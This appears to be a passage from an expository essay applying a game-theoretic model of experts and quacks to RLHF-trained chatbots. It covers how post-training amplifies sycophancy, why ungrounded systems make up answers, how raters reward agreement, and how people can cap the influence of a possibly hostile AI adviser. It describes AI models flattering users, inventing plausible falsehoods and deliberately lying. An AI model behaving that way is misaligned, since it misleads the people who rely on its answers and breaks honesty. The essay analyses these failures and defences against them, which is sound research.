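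In equilibrium, judges have no direct reason to favour extreme claims, because in a tie both speakers are equally likely to be the expert. They would have a reason if quacks kept to the middle, since most of the consistent extreme claims would then come from experts. But judges would first have to learn how quacks talk. After dozens of rounds, Meloso and colleagues' evaluators rated reports as if reporters lied less at the higher prior, when they actually lied more. Alysandratos and colleagues told their participants exactly how the Populist worked, and most still chose him.

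An experiment could test this by putting people in the judge's position and having a computer play the quack. With a noise bound of 0.3, both messages would be consistent in about 27% of rounds, or about 17 rounds in a session of 64. If the quack spread his messages evenly over the scale, the judges' choices in those rounds would show whether they favour extreme claims even when experience gives them no reason to. If he kept to the middle, their choices would show whether they can learn to favour extreme claims.

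## Comparing AI chatbots: what the theory predicts and what is observed

Companies first train a chatbot to predict text, then adjust it to give answers people like, which is called post-training. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a person sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. This choice is the leading application of Hörner and Onuchic's theory. The human rater is the judge, and the chatbots are speakers rewarded only for being picked.

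### From choices to a reward score

Developers use the raters' choices to fit a reward model, a program that gives every answer a score. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, describe the usual version. If two answers have scores r₁ and r₂, a rater prefers the first with probability

1/(1 + exp(r₂ - r₁)).

The developers then train the chatbot to earn high scores without changing its original behaviour too much. In the ideal case, this multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(b × score) and rescales the results to add up to one, where b measures how strongly the training favours high scores.

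Hard training can turn a small preference among raters into a large change in behaviour. One example is *sycophancy*, the tendency to endorse a user's view even when it is wrong. Suppose a user's question contains a mistake, and before post-training the chatbot agrees with it 30% of the time. Raters prefer the agreeing answer to the correcting one 60% of the time, so its score is 0.41 higher. If all agreeing answers score the same, and so do all correcting ones, the chatbot will agree 39% of the time at b = 1 and 76% at b = 5.

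Shapira and colleagues note that the effect almost disappears if the chatbot is confident in its own knowledge whatever the user believes. A chatbot that originally agreed with the mistake 2% of the time would agree 3% of the time at b = 1, but 13% of the time at b = 5, so confidence protects less when training is stronger. In their experiments, scores that favoured agreement were common.

### Grounded and ungrounded systems

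Suppose a rater asks two chatbots when the bridge in a small town opened. One has found the town's records, and the other makes up a plausible year without a source. Hörner and Onuchic call these systems grounded and ungrounded, and they correspond to the expert and the quack, respectively. The rater's private signal is a photograph she has seen of the bridge from the 1930s, which lets her reject 1952 but not 1911 or 1926.

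In the honest equilibrium, the grounded system reports what it found, so every false answer comes from the ungrounded one. Hörner and Onuchic offer this as a theory of hallucinations, the false answers chatbots make up. In the main model, the invented answers have the same distribution as the true ones. If one small-town bridge in ten opened before 1880, one invented date in ten will also fall before 1880.

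If correct answers cluster tightly, an ungrounded system's invented answers lean towards what the rater already finds plausible, because an unusual guess would fit her knowledge too rarely for any preference for unusual answers to make up for it. They also lean that way if the system has the better reputation, since she will then tend to pick it whenever its answer could be true. A famous chatbot without a source should therefore make errors that the rater finds more plausible than those of an obscure one. Hörner and Onuchic suggest testing these predictions by varying the subject of the questions, or by telling raters which system wrote each answer.

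They call these safe errors sycophantic, meaning that they match what the rater privately finds plausible. Most researchers instead measure sycophancy as agreement with a view the user has stated. A rater can discourage safe errors by favouring the less expected of two plausible answers.

### How well the model fits real training

Training often compares several answers from one model. If they all had the same sources, they are all grounded or all ungrounded, which violates the theory's assumption that exactly one adviser is an expert. When all the answers are grounded, a rater who favours extreme claims can train the model to exaggerate. When none are, she rewards whichever made-up answer sounds best. The theory still applies if developers give the needed document to only one of two copies of the model. A single model can then learn both roles, reporting the answer when it has the document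 and guessing when it does not.

The equilibrium also works with a varied audience, so the problem comes from converting raters' votes into scores, not from having many raters. Suppose that, against the true answer, a safe guess gets 20% of the votes on every question, while a bold guess gets 38% on half of the questions and 2% on the rest. Both guesses average 20%, so rewarding votes would favour neither. But by the formula above, the safe guess scores 1.4 below the truth and the bold one 2.2 below it on average. Training on scores can therefore favour safe guesses even when raters give bold ones exactly the bonus they need. Hörner and Onuchic's proof that the expert is honest uses his chance of being picked, so it does not cover rewards based on scores.

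The speakers in the model know whether they are informed, whereas a chatbot may be unable to distinguish what it learned from what it made up. In the main model, this does not change how often the rater picks the grounded system. Suppose a chatbot's answer is either the truth or a random draw from all the possible truths, and it cannot tell which. Changing the answer would lower its chance of being picked if the answer is true, and would make no difference if it is random, because every message serves an uninformed speaker equally well. The chatbot therefore does best to report the answer it has. If made-up answers instead cluster around familiar ones, the rater has good reason to favour the unfamiliar answer, since it is more likely to have come from a source.

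Real chatbots can also decline to answer. In Hörner and Onuchic's game, admitting ignorance would give the win to the rival, so a system rewarded only for being picked has no reason to do it. But developers set the rewards, so they can reward such admissions, while the judge in the model cannot. With a noise bound of 0.2, an ungrounded system's guess wins 9.3% of the time, so the system would do better to say "I don't know" if that earned a tenth of the reward for being picked. The grounded system would still answer, and the rater could always tell the two apart. The prediction that ungrounded systems invent answers therefore applies only to training that rewards declining too little.

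### What raters have rewarded

There was evidence that raters could reward agreement before Hörner and Onuchic's paper. Sharma and colleagues found in 2024 that five AI assistants were sycophantic across a range of writing tasks. *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026) reports that the study also found that human preference data tended to favour answers that matched the user's views over accurate ones. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because the model had become so flattering that it was unreliable, according to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026).

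A chatbot may agree with a user because the user is right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore used an AI grader to classify both the user's claim and how much each answer agreed with it. They applied the grader to three datasets of human choices. In HH-RLHF, compiled by Anthropic, paid workers picked the more helpful answer. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public compared answers, usually from different models. Community Alignment drew its raters from five countries to capture a range of values.

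The table gives the share of comparisons in which raters chose the more agreeable answer minus the share in which they chose the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Factual and valid | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Factual and contested | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Moral or interpersonal, and contested | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
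| Moral or interpersonal, and invalid | +3.4 | +23.4 | -2.3 |

Raters preferred responses that agreed with the user, but only modestly overall, and often when agreement was warranted. This weakens the idea that people simply train chatbots to flatter them. Chatbot Arena is a partial exception, because its users strongly preferred agreement with invalid moral claims. Even when raters reward agreement for good reasons, a model may learn only that agreement is rewarded. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on these choices, so they could not say how much sycophancy such training would produce.

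AI systems also act as raters, and their instructions affect what they reward. In another experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small language model on the verdicts of an AI judge, which they told to reward either values such as supportiveness and social harmony or their opposites. After 1,000 training steps, the model agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time in the first case and 36.9% in the second. The researchers had picked 20 values that seemed likely to have this effect, and values chosen at random moved the results in both directions.

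### Are informed systems honest?

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested 14 finished models, from GPT-4o Mini to Claude 4.6 Opus, on users' claims with and without a short profile of the user. When the profile came directly before the claim, inappropriate agreement rose in every model, by 0.3 to 21.4 percentage points, with an average of 7. A profile of someone else made little difference.

This is some evidence against the prediction that informed systems are honest. A chatbot that simply reports what it knows should give the same answer to a factual question whatever a profile tells it about the user. But many of the test claims concerned morals or the user's view of himself, and it is unclear what source could support an answer to those. Better evidence against the prediction comes from a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, cited in *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius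 Loops?*, in which models complied with illogical medical requests up to 100% of the time. A missing source is a poor explanation for that compliance, since the requests themselves made no sense.

The theorem assumes a judge who cares only about finding the expert, so these results do not refute it. If a rater also enjoys agreement, a well-informed system may get higher ratings by agreeing with her than by reporting its information truthfully. The results do show that comparing answers is not enough to make real chatbots honest.

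Agreeing with a user is also different from inventing an answer. A 2025 survey by Huang and colleagues, which Hörner and Onuchic cite, lists RLHF as one possible source of hallucinations, but the theory is more specific about where they come from and how they are distributed. Researchers could test it by asking a chatbot the same questions with and without the document needed to answer them. The theory predicts false answers only when the document is missing. In the simplest case, those answers should also have the same distribution as the true ones.

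### Do raters favour the less expected answer?

The judge's preference for extreme claims matters only when both answers are plausible. The contested claims in the table come closest to this, since there is substantial evidence or expert opinion on both sides. Raters leaned towards the user's view of these claims in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, but only slightly in Community Alignment. If agreeable answers are also the expected ones, this is the opposite of what the equilibrium requires. But a user may hold an unusual view, so the agreeable answer may not be the expected one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also did not measure what each rater knew, so the two answers may not have seemed equally plausible to the rater.

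A preference of this size would do limited damage to the expert's honesty. Across all claims, when one answer was more agreeable than the other, raters chose it about 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. Suppose the noise bound is 0.3 and the judge picks the more moderate of two consistent messages 60% of the time. The quack then always says 0. If the state is x, between 0 and 0.6, an honest expert wins with probability

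0.4 + x.

If he also says 0, he wins half the time. He is therefore tempted to lie only when the truth is within 0.1 of the middle, which happens 10% of the time. The quack's behavior changes much more, because he always gives the safest answer instead of spreading his messages over the whole range. If real raters behave like this judge, ungrounded chatbots should make safer errors than the main model predicts.

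### When the AI may be hostile

*Robust Trust* (Dworczak and Smolin, 2026) studies how to use an AI that, unlike Hörner and Onuchic's ungrounded system, might aim to do harm. In its model, a person with some information of her own consults a single adviser, who reports his belief truthfully with a known probability and otherwise may say anything. She wants the best result she can guarantee, so she plans for the most damaging lies.

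Dworczak and Smolin prove that she should choose a *trust region*, a set of reports that she takes at face value. She treats any report outside it as if it were the closest safe one inside, a practice known as clipping. Their example is a doctor deciding whether to order more tests for a patient who is equally likely to be sick or healthy. She and the AI each have independent evidence, and she values correct decisions about sick and healthy patients equally. If the AI is truthful with probability a, above one half, the lower end of her trust region is

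(√((1 - a)(1 + 2a)) - (1 - a))/(2a),

and the upper end is one minus this. At a = 0.75 she trusts reported probabilities of sickness between 36% and 64%. Even at a = 0.99 the region runs only from 8% to 92%.

Suppose a is 0.75, the AI reports a 95% chance that the patient is sick, and her own evidence implies a 30% chance. If she took the report at face value, the combined chance would be 89%, and she would order the tests. If she clips the report to 64%, the combined chance is 43%, and she does not order them. She can still use the AI, but even a nearly certain report is not enough for her to order the tests without support from her own evidence.

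If a is one half or less, she should ignore the AI, because a hostile adviser can lie often enough to make his reports worthless. This may be harder when there are more possible states. Suppose ten diagnoses are equally likely and the adviser always knows the right one. To make his reports uninformative, he must name each diagnosis equally often whatever the truth is, which he cannot do if he is truthful more than 10% of the time. An adviser who is probably hostile can therefore still give valuable advice.

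In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) limit the damage by restricting what the AI learns about patients. In their model, a correct treatment is worth 1, an unnecessary one is worth −1, and leaving a patient untreated is worth 0. The designer knows what share of patients need treatment but not how their other attributes relate to that need. The AI's account of this relationship must be consistent with the known share.

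Suppose 30% of patients need treatment. If the designer reveals an attribute that singles out 10% of patients, a helpful AI can at best get those patients treated correctly, for a gain of 0.1. A hostile AI can at worst get the same number treated unnecessarily, for a loss of 0.1. It cannot persuade the designer to treat the other 90%, because the designer would do so only if at least half of them needed treatment, which is impossible when only 30% of all patients do.

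The restriction works less well when the known share is closer to one half. If 40% need treatment and the attribute singles out 40% of patients, a helpful AI can identify everyone who needs it, for a gain of 0.4. But a hostile AI can claim that two thirds of the other 60% need treatment when none of them do, for a loss of 0.6. An attribute that singles out just under 20% of patients limits both the gain and the loss to about 0.2. A designer should choose this narrower attribute if the weight on the worst case is between one third and one half. The designer should reveal the full 40% attribute if the weight is lower, and nothing if it is higher.

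Both models limit how much one AI can change a decision. Hörner and Onuchic's judge must choose between two speakers, so she can favour extreme claims, while Dworczak and Smolin's doctor caps their influence. In the doctor's case, a hostile adviser does the most damage with an extreme report, so in equilibrium only truthful advisers send the moderate reports inside the trust region. The judge instead faces quacks who are tempted to make moderate claims, and she offsets that temptation by giving extreme claims a bonus.

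"Extreme" also means something different in each case. The doctor is wary of near-certainty, such as a 99% chance of sickness, while the judge favours an unusual value, such as a very early date for a bridge. The judge can also favour a claim without believing it, because in a tie she thinks both claims are equally likely to be true.
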